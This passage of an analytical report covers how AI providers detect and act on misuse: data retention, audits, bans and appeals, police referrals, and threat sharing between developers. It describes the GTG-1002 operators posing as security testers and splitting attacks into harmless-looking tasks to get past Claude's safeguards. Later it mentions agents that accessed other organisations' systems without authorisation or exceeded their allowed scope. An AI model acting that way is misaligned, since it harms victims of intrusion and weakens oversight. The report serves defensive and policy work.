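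Some business customers have "zero data retention" contracts, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and replies. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but the provider can't look back for patterns across requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. Since June 2026, Anthropic has by default required 30 days' retention for its most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, other models keep their existing settings, and eligible customers can temporarily use some of the most capable ones without retention.

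Anthropic doesn't give the share of its traffic that is under zero retention. The nearest indication is in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which lists the companies it consulted about an alternative: more than 100 customers, a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. The list shows strong interest among large companies, but not how many of them use zero retention or how much they use it.

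Under the alternative, which Anthropic plans to introduce in phases from autumn 2026, customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send any flags to the customer. OpenAI is testing a similar system that would send OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying text, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Both systems could find patterns that now go undetected. But if only the customer's staff read the flagged material, the provider may not learn which flags were correct, so precision would also become hard to measure. The staff would also be poor judges of misuse that their own managers had approved.

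**Models served through other companies' clouds.** Of the four gaps, only this one has a good figure for its size. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue came through those three companies in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. The developer may never receive what these customers write. AWS's *Data retention* states that Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, doesn't share customers' content with the models' developers. For some models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Amazon doesn't keep the content either.

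The 48 percent is a share of money, and the share of conversations could be quite different. It may also include customers of a separate product on Amazon's cloud for which Anthropic handles the retained data itself. Amazon examines at least some of the remaining cloud traffic. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated checks, with possible human review of flagged traffic to Anthropic's Fable models. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, however, Amazon keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged. Nobody can later draw a random sample of the rest, so the first method of estimating recall is impossible there.

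**Work split between providers.** Someone who writes malware with one company's model and phishing messages with another's may look harmless to both. Neither company can measure how often this happens without the other's records. Market shares at least show how little one provider may see. Emarketer, a market research firm, forecast that 5.4 percent of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6 percent for ChatGPT and 27.4 percent for Gemini, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Many people use more than one of these, mostly for innocent reasons, so the figures don't show how often people deliberately split their work.

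### What outside researchers could check in 2026

The public usually cannot check what a provider says its records show. Anthropic believes its 2026 pilot was the first in which outsiders ran public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. The partners were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. Each group wrote its own set of questions, and Claude answered each set for about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers received tallies and descriptions of clusters, but no raw text.

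Stanford examined what work people give to Claude, and found that more than half of conversations involved tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. Oxford studied users' feelings, and METR studied how much time coding agents save. None of the three set out to study misuse, but some of the clusters described people breaking Anthropic's rules.

The contracts let Anthropic review the work for user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. It could not stop a group from publishing a result because the result was embarrassing. Anthropic's staff did have the final decision on which clusters to hand over, and they altered or removed a few:

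| Group | Share of clusters altered or removed | Share of conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford row leaves out one question. Anthropic withdrew all the results for that question because it suspected that bad wording had made the clusters misleading. Where clusters described misuse, Anthropic withheld only details of how users had got round its safeguards. That is a sensible precaution, but those details would also be the most direct evidence of where the safeguards fail. The researchers had to accept Anthropic's brief explanation of each change.

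This kind of access can show that a type of misuse is common enough to form a cluster, even if the provider has never mentioned it publicly. It also lets somebody other than the provider choose the question. It can't show whether the provider caught the people involved, because the researchers received no record of flags or bans to compare with the clusters.

The researchers also couldn't check whether Claude had labelled a conversation correctly. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Anthropic's own traffic, and some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories in the real study. If a cluster's description mentioned requests for malware, an outsider couldn't tell whether they came from criminals, students or people asking how to remove it.

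The sample was also narrow, since it included only the Free, Pro and Max plans and excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers. Subscriptions brought in $789 million of Anthropic's nearly $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025, or about 17 percent, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Revenue understates consumer use, because free users pay nothing, but most of the paid use was outside the study. For METR, Anthropic sampled only consumers who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models, and someone using the coding tool for crime might well have refused.

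The tool would have missed rare misuse in any case. If 100 in ten million conversations were misuse, a sample of 250,000 would contain two or three of them, and the tool drops clusters that small. The higher minimum cluster size that Anthropic plans after the Imperial audit will protect users better but also hide more misuse.

In a future programme, outside researchers could test detection directly without seeing anybody's conversations. They would write their own test cases, run them through accounts that the provider couldn't recognise as theirs, and publish the share that the provider caught. They might also think of threats that the provider's staff had not.

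### What transparency reports measure

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. Abuse may have increased, detection may have improved, or Anthropic may have applied its rules more widely. We can't tell which from the number of bans, so it doesn't measure recall. It isn't a count of misuse either, because one spammer may lose a thousand accounts, and Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists other grounds for a ban, such as opening an account from an unsupported location.

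Appeals are more informative, but only about precision. The table's figures come from Anthropic's pages, except the appeal figures for late 2025, which come from *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a blog post that quotes Anthropic's page for that period.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
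| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The share of successful appeals roughly tripled as the number of bans rose sharply. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or it may have become more willing to reverse a ban. If each reversal corrected a mistake, at least 42,000 bans were wrong, or about 0.4 percent of the total. If the people who didn't appeal had been wrongly banned as often as those who did, there would have been about 1.2 million wrong bans. The true number is probably much lower, because an innocent user has more reason to appeal than a spammer with a thousand accounts. But some innocent users won't have appealed, and the published figures don't show how many.

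The child-safety figures are more useful because they separate detection methods. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American body that receives them. Matches with known images accounted for 12,614, and a classifier for new material accounted for 2,018. With only the list of known images, Anthropic would have missed those 2,018 cases, but the figures don't show how many new images the classifier missed.

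Anthropic could get a partial answer from material it already has. The images that matched the list are confirmed cases, so it could measure what share of them the classifier would have flagged without the list. This would give an estimate of recall, which the number of reports can't provide, though the estimate might be too high if engineers had trained the classifier on similar images. For other misuse, a provider could publish the results of its planted tests and the share of confirmed cases that it first learned about from outsiders. A rise in that share would suggest that the scans were missing a larger share of misuse, unless outsiders had begun to report more.

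## Retention, human review and action on flagged accounts

A provider can count requests for fake reviews without knowing who made them, but it can't close an account, warn a victim or call the police unless somebody finds out whose account it is. Counting and enforcement use the same conversations and sometimes the same software, but they need different privacy rules. An error in enforcement hurts a particular person instead of just making a percentage slightly wrong.

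### From a cluster to a person

According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, employees have no access to raw conversations in research runs of Anthropic Insights. In safety runs, authorised staff can link the results to accounts. Tamkin and colleagues explain that a few designated members of Anthropic's Trust and Safety team review suspicious clusters in a secure environment, where they may read conversations flagged for breaking the rules. During the checks before the 2024 American elections, a suspicious cluster often led to further runs of the tool and then to limited reading by staff. Anthropic removed accounts only if that reading justified it.

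Doing a second run before staff read any conversations exposes fewer people's conversations to them. Suppose a cluster of 240 requests to write business reviews comes from 90 accounts. The second run might set aside 150 requests from people who had really visited the businesses, leaving 90 requests from 12 accounts. Staff would then read conversations from 12 accounts instead of 90.

Tamkin and colleagues describe which staff may move from a cluster to the accounts behind it, but not how suspicious the cluster must be first. A provider could require a written reason and a second person's approval each time. An auditor could then check whether staff had opened conversations out of curiosity. Anthropic's published research in 2024 used only personal accounts, while its safety runs included some business traffic. Neither covered trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

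### How long the records last

Staff can investigate only data the provider still holds. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* covers personal accounts, and its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* covers business accounts. Google's *Abuse monitoring* applies to developers who build on its Gemini models. The table combines the rules in these documents with the companies' rules for other services.

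| Service | Ordinary conversations | Flagged or reviewed conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, personal plans | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days. Up to 5 years without identifying details if the user allows training | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 |
| Anthropic, API | 30 days | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 |
| Anthropic, most capable models | At least 30 days by default, with a temporary exemption for eligible businesses | Longer during a safety investigation |
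| OpenAI, ChatGPT personal plans (2025 rules) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Longer for security or legal reasons |
| OpenAI, API | Up to 30 days | Longer if necessary to prevent harm |
| OpenAI, zero retention | Not kept for abuse monitoring | Images that may show child sexual abuse, for manual review |
| Google, Gemini app | According to the user's settings, with a minimum of 72 hours | Up to 3 years if a human reviewer has read them |
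| Google, Gemini API | 55 days | 55 days |
| Google Cloud, most models | Not logged for abuse monitoring | Prompts up to 90 days |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" models | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |

A wrong flag affects the user even if nobody acts on it. Anthropic can keep flagged text from its API for two years instead of deleting it after 30 days. It may then keep the classifier's score for up to five more years without the text that produced it, so nobody could check whether the score was right.

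At all three companies, some employees or other reviewers can read flagged material. For its most capable models, Anthropic limits this access to a small set of approved people and records each use in a log they can't alter. Users with personal Google accounts can turn off chat saving, but Google may still have people review chats to protect its service and the public. In 2025 Google kept reviewed chats for up to three years, but stored them separately from the user's account, so they are of little use for tracing an abuser. An automated assessment by Terms.Law from June 2026 gives the same retention period.

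Business customers have more control. Google says an employer's administrator can choose to keep Gemini chats for a fixed period, such as three months or three years, or indefinitely. Google Cloud exempts customers with a master agreement, probably the larger ones, from its ordinary logging of suspicious prompts, and others can apply for an exemption. But it logs everything sent to "Advanced AI" models, which include Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. Customers who use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Google Cloud must also agree to share the data with Anthropic, although Anthropic writes that the data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's systems analyse the data there.

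OpenAI can make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe harm. Staff may then read whatever the classifiers flag. OpenAI must notify the customer in writing beforehand, which is fair to honest customers but also gives anyone misusing the model a chance to stop before the change takes effect.

Long records are most useful against slow campaigns. Suppose a spy asks a harmless-looking question every ten days, and the pattern becomes recognisable after six questions. A 30-day log contains only three or four questions at a time, while a one-year log contains about 36. The two-year rule for flagged text doesn't help, because no single question is suspicious enough to flag.

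Keeping logs for longer also leaves more data that a thief could steal or a court could demand. In May 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright lawsuit by the *New York Times*. The order covered the chats of millions of people with no part in the dispute, including chats they had deleted themselves. It didn't affect zero-retention customers, whose conversations OpenAI hadn't stored.

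Many companies with strict duties of confidentiality would not accept even 30 days of data retention. Anthropic announced its switch to customer-held logs less than three months after introducing the requirement, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, in which the safety signal contains only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI can use this signal to decide whether to act against the customer, who may share the underlying text to appeal. This protects secrets well, but OpenAI might restrict a hospital's access without having read anything, and the hospital might have to disclose confidential records to prove that its use was legitimate.

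### What data-protection law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a provider to scan conversations for abuse only if it has a legal basis, which will often be its "legitimate interests". To rely on these, the provider has to show that its aim is lawful, that the scanning is necessary for that aim, and that users' interests and rights don't outweigh it. It must also tell users what it does with their data, use the data only for compatible purposes, and keep only what it needs for as long as it needs it.

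These rules favour narrow searches. A provider can more easily justify a classifier that checks every message for malware and keeps only the high scores than a team that browses private chats for anything odd. Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations to estimate recall needs its own justification, because nearly everyone in the sample will be innocent.

Conversations with an assistant also contain a lot about health, religion and sex. The GDPR gives such information extra protection, and a company can't process it on the basis of legitimate interests alone. A separate article restricts records of criminal offences, so a company that keeps a list of suspected fraudsters may need specific authority in national law. It is still unclear how far these provisions allow companies to scan everything people tell an assistant.

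The regulation also generally gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made without human involvement if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit agreement. Losing an account might count as a significant effect if a small business runs on it, but probably wouldn't if it is a free account used for recipes.

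A token human check may not satisfy this rule. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if another party relies heavily on it. A reviewer who approves every ban a classifier recommends would therefore offer the user and the provider weak protection.

### From a flag to a ban

Someone has to decide how urgently the provider should review each flag. If a provider receives 1,000 flags a day and each takes ten minutes to read, reviewing one day's flags takes about 167 hours. Triage ranks flags by the potential harm, the strength of the evidence and whether the harm is still going on. If the ranking is wrong, a threat to somebody's life may wait behind hundreds of spam messages. Google may send a Gemini API project for human review if the project consistently shows suspicious activity. This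 avoids reading every isolated false alarm, but a provider also needs a rule for single requests that are serious enough to review before a pattern appears.

A human reviewer can often see what a classifier missed, such as an earlier message in which the user explains that the flagged threats are lines for a play. But review also means that a stranger reads a private conversation. Reviewers can limit this intrusion by starting with the flagged passage and opening more only if they need it. Tamkin and colleagues add that the material can distress reviewers. Reviewers can also wrongly clear an abuser, whom colleagues may then trust because somebody has already checked him.

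Linking accounts helps the provider deal with a whole operation instead of one login, but it also means that one error can affect many accounts. Suppose eight employees of a small firm share a payment card and one of them sells malware. If the provider treats the shared card as proof that all eight are involved, the other seven lose their accounts for something a colleague did. It is safer to treat the link as a reason to examine the other accounts, then judge each by its own conduct.

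For less serious violations, a warning may be enough. Google lists four possible steps for the Gemini API: an email to discuss the problem, a limit on use, a temporary suspension and, as a last resort, permanent closure. In 2024, Anthropic generally did not remove an account for a single piece of sexually explicit content. It did remove the network of role-play accounts mentioned earlier, because those accounts were coordinated.

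A warning suits a customer who misunderstood a rule, but it would prompt a malware seller to hide his work better. A ban immediately stops him from using that account, but he may move to another provider, where the first can no longer see what he is doing. If a provider bans a business by mistake, all of that business's customers may lose the service too.

Appeals correct some of these mistakes. Anthropic, for example, overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026. Appeals work best when someone other than the original reviewer decides them and the user knows what they are accused of. An honest user can say very little in reply to "You broke our fraud rules", but if told "You asked for 40 reviews by invented patients", he can explain that he was building a test for a spam filter. However, a full account of the evidence would teach a seller of fake reviews what to avoid. The provider can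 usually name the conduct without disclosing how it was detected.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people made only a few important decisions in each attack.

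The operators had told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defences. Like the Yemeni weapons group, they split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless, so reviewers had to connect many requests to see the campaign.

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and investigated for ten days. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities. Waiting until it had found every account and then closing them all at once might have revealed more of the group's methods and given the operators less warning. But the delay would have been hard to defend, because Anthropic would have been letting the group keep using its model to break into real victims' systems.

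Telling victims early lets them change passwords, close the route the attackers used and look for stolen data. But a mistaken notice can send a company's security staff searching for a break-in that never happened. That could have happened here, because Claude's reports of what it had obtained sometimes included login details that didn't work, or public information presented as secret. Anthropic's staff couldn't treat those reports as proof. A careful notice would separate the attacker's actions recorded in the logs from the model's claims.

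Outside specialists criticised how little evidence Anthropic published. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, and others complained that the report contained no technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other defenders could search for. Anthropic also named no victims and did not publish its evidence for attributing the attacks to China. The published report first described thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic later corrected to thousands of requests, often several per second.

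The criticism is fair, especially of the attribution and the estimate of 80 to 90 percent, which outsiders couldn't check. It doesn't show that the campaign was invented. Anthropic may have given indicators privately to victims and authorities, and some details could have identified the victims. Still, it could probably have published server addresses or descriptions of the attackers' tools without exposing anyone, so that defenders elsewhere could search for them.

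### The Tumbler Ridge case and referral to police

DW reports that on 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, before taking her own life. OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT account of hers in June 2025. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its staff had considered telling the police at the time.

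O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who considered both whether the user had broken the rules and whether to inform the police. The conversations described violent scenarios, according to ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. About a dozen employees reviewed the account, and some wanted to contact the police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an advocacy page by the law firm Edelson based on the same report.

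OpenAI's threshold for a referral was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Its reviewers found no credible and imminent planning, so they closed the account without telling anyone outside the company. The published evidence supports the claim that OpenAI had seen enough to worry some of its staff eight months before the shooting, but not Edelson's suggestion that it potentially knew about the shooting in advance. It is unclear whether a referral would have prevented the attack.

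O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a person planning violence may not mention a target, a method and a time to a chatbot. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account. OpenAI also promised a direct contact point for the Canadian police and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

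According to the letter, OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months" before late February, so the work probably started before the attack. If so, applying the new criteria to accounts it had already banned might have led a reviewer to look at the attacker's account again. Rechecking banned accounts would be sensible whenever a provider lowers its threshold, and is a good reason to keep the records of serious cases for longer than 30 days. After the shooting, OpenAI gave the police information about the attacker's use of ChatGPT, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*, so it evidently still had some record of the account.

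OpenAI's system for detecting people who return after a ban also failed. The company discovered the attacker's second account only after her name became public. A ban without a referral depends heavily on such a system, because otherwise it may do little more than make the person register again.

The civil-liberties objection to wider referral is that most people who write about violence to a chatbot will never hurt anyone. Some are writing fiction, some are angry, and some are describing thoughts that frighten them. Suppose a company finds violent material that breaks its rules in 5,000 accounts a year, and five of those accounts belong to future attackers. With a strict threshold, it refers 50 accounts to the police, including one attacker's. With a more flexible threshold, it refers 1,000, including four attackers'. The company then reports three more attackers, along with 947 more people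 who weren't going to attack anyone. These figures are invented, but real attackers are certainly rare among people who write about violence.

The harm from a wrong referral depends largely on what the police do next. A conversation with a trained officer may be a small burden, but an armed visit to someone in a mental health crisis can end in injury or death, and a police record may affect the person for years. People who expect to be reported may also stop telling an assistant about violent thoughts, so it could no longer direct them to help. Referrals also raise a constitutional concern, because police in many countries need a warrant to search private messages, and a company that scans all of them and volunteers what it finds gives officers much of the same information without one.

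The law leaves much of this decision to the provider. American law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, but OpenAI chose the threshold it applied to the Tumbler Ridge account. The GDPR's preamble recognises that a company may have a legitimate interest in reporting possible crimes or threats to public security in individual cases. This supports referring a specific case much better than it supports routinely transferring every violent conversation.

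OpenAI was probably right to stop expecting a stated target, method and time, because few people would supply all three. But a wider threshold needs other limits. Reviewers can send the police the relevant passages and the person's identity instead of the whole chat history, and they can refer the person to a crisis service instead of the police when self-harm seems more likely than harm to others. The provider can also publish how many people it refers and, where the police will share this, how many referrals uncovered a real danger. O'Leary promised work on transparency about referrals but gave no figures, so the Canadian public couldn't tell from the letter how much wider the new threshold was.

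## Exchanging threat information between developers

A provider that closes the fraud ring's accounts can't stop the operators from subscribing to a competitor's assistant the same day. The competitor has no threat model for the ring and has heard from none of its victims. In the earlier estimate, an assistant added $48,000 a month to the ring's takings. If the competitor took three months to find the ring by itself, the delay would cost savers $144,000. If a warning from the first provider cut the delay to a week, the cost would fall to about $11,000.

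The operators could also split their work between two assistants, asking one for affectionate messages and the other for excuses about blocked withdrawals. Neither provider would have much reason to investigate until it learned that both kinds of request belonged to one scam.

### A record that another company can use

Suppose the first provider's scans pick out 13 accounts. Reviewers confirm that 12 belong to the ring and that the other belongs to a fraud trainer. The provider closes the 12 accounts on 2 November 2026, and its analyst writes this record for other companies:

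| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour pattern | Operators write to many strangers in one persona, build trust over weeks, steer them to a fake trading site, then ask the assistant for reasons why a customer must pay before withdrawing. |
| Indicators | The address of the trading site. The persona, a widowed engineer who trades in his spare time. Several accounts that share a card or device and work the same shifts. |
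| Test results | A rule of three or more flags a month picked out 13 of about a million accounts, and 12 were real. Recall unknown. |
| Innocent matches | Victims who ask about the site, fraud trainers, sales teams. |
| Confidence | High that the group runs a scam and writes its replies with an assistant. Low for the losses. |
| Expiry | Site address, 2 December 2026. Persona, 2 February 2027. Behaviour pattern, 7 April 2027, when the threat model is due for review. |
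| Handling | Indicators for the recipient's own staff only. Behaviour pattern for any AI provider. |
| Left out | Conversations, names, account details, card numbers and the victims' message histories. |

The analyst describes the persona in her own words because a scammer's messages are still a user's conversation, and the chats he pastes in also contain his victims' words. She leaves out the card numbers, even in hashed form, because hashing wouldn't hide them. Of the usual 16 digits, the first six identify the issuer and the last is a check digit that can be calculated from the rest. Someone who knows the first six therefore has only a billion possibilities to try, and a computer can hash them all within minutes. Other companies can still search their own records for accounts that share a card.

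A recipient should treat a match as a reason to review an account, not to ban it. Suppose that at the second company, 1 in 1,000 of the accounts asking about withdrawal fees belongs to the ring. If the persona appears in 60 percent of the ring's accounts and 0.1 percent of the innocent ones, a matching account has about a 38 percent chance of belonging to the ring. That is far higher than the initial 0.1 percent, but most matching accounts would still be innocent.

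The recipient should also report back what it found and whether it searched because of the record, so that the first company doesn't mistake the result for independent confirmation.

### STIX and the Traffic Light Protocol

Computer security teams already have a common format for such records, called STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression). This standard from the industry body OASIS defines objects such as threat actors, malware and indicators, and the relationships between them. In version 2.1, an indicator must have a pattern to search for and a date from which it is valid. It can also have an end date and a confidence score from 0 to 100. The analyst could write the fake site's address as a pattern, and another company's software could start searching for it within minutes. She could revoke the indicator later if it proved wrong, and recipients could send back a "sighting" when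 they found a match.

The Traffic Light Protocol is a set of labels for who may receive a piece of information. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains it. The current version has five labels, which could apply to the ring as follows:

| Label | Who may receive the information | Example from the fraud case |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals the sender gives it to | A suspected operator's name, for one investigator |
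| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | The indicators |
| AMBER | The same people, and clients who need it | Advice for businesses that run apps on the model |
| GREEN | The wider professional community, but not the public | The behaviour pattern |
| CLEAR | Anyone | A warning to savers |

The labels restrict who may read shared information but not how readers may use it. A company that received a rival's collection of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) could use it to improve a commercial product without breaking an AMBER+STRICT label.

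STIX works best for things that software can match exactly, such as files and addresses. Version 2.1 has no standard object for a prompt, a model or a tool call. An analyst can describe these in free text or define an extension, but another company's software can't act on an extension it doesn't recognise. For a sign that depends on meaning, such as a request for a convincing excuse, a written policy that the recipient's own large model can apply would be more useful. The sender could add 50 artificial conversations, each labelled with the correct answer, so the recipient could check whether its model applies the policy the same way.

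Unwanted behaviour by a model is harder to record than a software flaw. A given version of a program either contains a flaw or doesn't, but a model may misbehave in only some runs. If an agent exceeds its authorised scope in 5 percent of runs, a company that repeats the test 20 times has about a 36 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. The record should therefore include the model's version, instructions, tools and permissions, and the number of runs. In an article by Muncaster (2026), *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that when a model uses access it shouldn't have, there is no patch to issue and often no signature to match.

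### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The best-known private channel between large developers is an agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's six members signed in March 2025. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Sharing is voluntary, and Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* restricts it to members for the time being. It covers three categories:

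- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses in a model's safety or security. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share who the attackers might be, how they work and what technical traces they leave.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with chemical or biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

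Unlike the Traffic Light Protocol, the agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses: detecting threats, monitoring for misuse, preparing for incidents, evaluating models, improving safeguards, finding flaws in a company's own systems, safety research, internal safety policies, and safety-specific model development. The last can include generating artificial training data to close a known gap. A member that received jailbreaks from a rival could therefore train its model to resist them, but presumably couldn't use them in its marketing.

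The Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with competition law. The narrow categories and permitted uses probably achieve much of this, because members have no reason to discuss prices or customers and may not use one another's secrets in ordinary product development. But the full agreement isn't public, as a commenter notes in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces it. The same commenter thinks a private channel could still be valuable, because a company's lawyers may let it share sensitive research with other laboratories even if they wouldn't let it publish that research.

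In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts about biology and cybersecurity. In May, the Forum wrote that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

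These claims are plausible, but the Forum has published no counts to check them against. It could report how many items members shared, how many were new to the recipients and how many led to a change in a safeguard, without disclosing their contents. Exchanging 200 jailbreaks would be much less useful if the recipients already knew 180 of them.

The fraud ring doesn't seem to fit any of the three categories. Its operators pay for their subscriptions and don't attack the model, and writing affectionate messages is unlikely to count as a capability of concern. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* still defines threats as attempts to access or manipulate models without authorisation. If an operator used a jailbreak, members could share information about the jailbreak but apparently not about the scam. Members may share more than this in practice, because the Forum has helped brief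 researchers at other member companies on OpenAI's threat reports, which also cover ordinary misuse.

The Forum argues that a narrow scope brings together the teams who can fix a particular problem and limits how much irrelevant material they receive. That makes sense for biological weapons, where few people at each company have the right expertise. It doesn't help fraud teams, who would need a similar agreement of their own.

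### Sharing against distillation

Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Developers often do this with their own models, but it becomes adversarial when a competitor does it without permission. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported, based on unnamed sources, that the three companies were using the Forum to help detect such copying. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Anthropic, Google and the Forum declined to comment.

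Developers have good reason to share information about attempts to copy their models, because a copier can spread its requests across several providers. Suppose a company wants a million answers and collects a quarter of them from each of four providers, using 500 accounts at each. Each account then needs only 500 answers, no more than a busy programmer might request. If the providers compared the types of question and the timing of the requests, they might recognise a single operation.

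The Forum's executive director gave the security reason to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) said that distillation transfers a model's capabilities but not its safeguards. A foreign government could use the copy for cyberattacks, and so could anyone else if the copier released it openly.

The commercial reason is just as clear, since a cheap copy takes customers from the original. According to the Hindustan Times, US officials estimate that this costs American laboratories billions of dollars a year in profit, but the figure comes from one anonymous person. By April, the three companies had not shown how much Chinese progress depended on distillation. They could measure suspicious requests, but these don't show how much a student model learned from the answers.

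The security reason is strongest when the copier wants dangerous abilities, such as finding flaws in software, and weak when the copier wants a better customer-service chatbot. The commercial reason applies in both cases. These cases would be hard to separate cleanly, because a model that improves at general programming will probably also improve at cyberattacks. Still, all nine permitted uses concern safety or security, so a member that used shared information mainly to compete with a cheaper rival would be interpreting the agreement too loosely. As far as is publicly known, members have used the channel against a threat to their own revenue but not against fraud, which harms other people.

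Sharing threat information can't stop every form of model copying. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but that copiers can also buy conversations from third parties. Those conversations may come from people using the models for ordinary purposes, so providers could not tell from any of their records that someone was building a copy.

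### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, has proposed a channel for sharing information about incidents caused by AI agents. It published a draft for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) on 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), Hugging Face was among the organisations that helped write the draft.

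Members would report an incident if an AI system accessed another organisation's system without authorisation, breached confidential information, or went on probing a live target after its operator suspected that this was unauthorised. They would also report certain near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes the proposed timetable:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
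| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Send SAFE a first confidential report | Four business days |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate | 30 days |
| Report on repairs | 90 days |

Cybersecurity Dive also mentions a 72-hour limit for notifying customers. Members would have to preserve prompts, records of the agent's actions, tool calls, permissions and credentials, which is most of what another company would need to reproduce the behaviour. SAFE would look for failures that recur across incidents and could publish tests and detection rules.

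Under the draft, a company would have to report an incident even if the model believed its target was simulated, which was the misunderstanding behind Anthropic's July incidents. But the false homicide tip and the fraud ring would probably fall outside the draft's categories, since neither involved a break-in.

Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes an account of an agent that probes a boundary and fails. The Hugging Face case partly supports him. OpenAI's responders found the message board on 27 June. If OpenAI had told SAFE about it within four business days, other developers might have checked their own agents in early July. But on-call staff who saw no need to stop the test might not have reported the message board.

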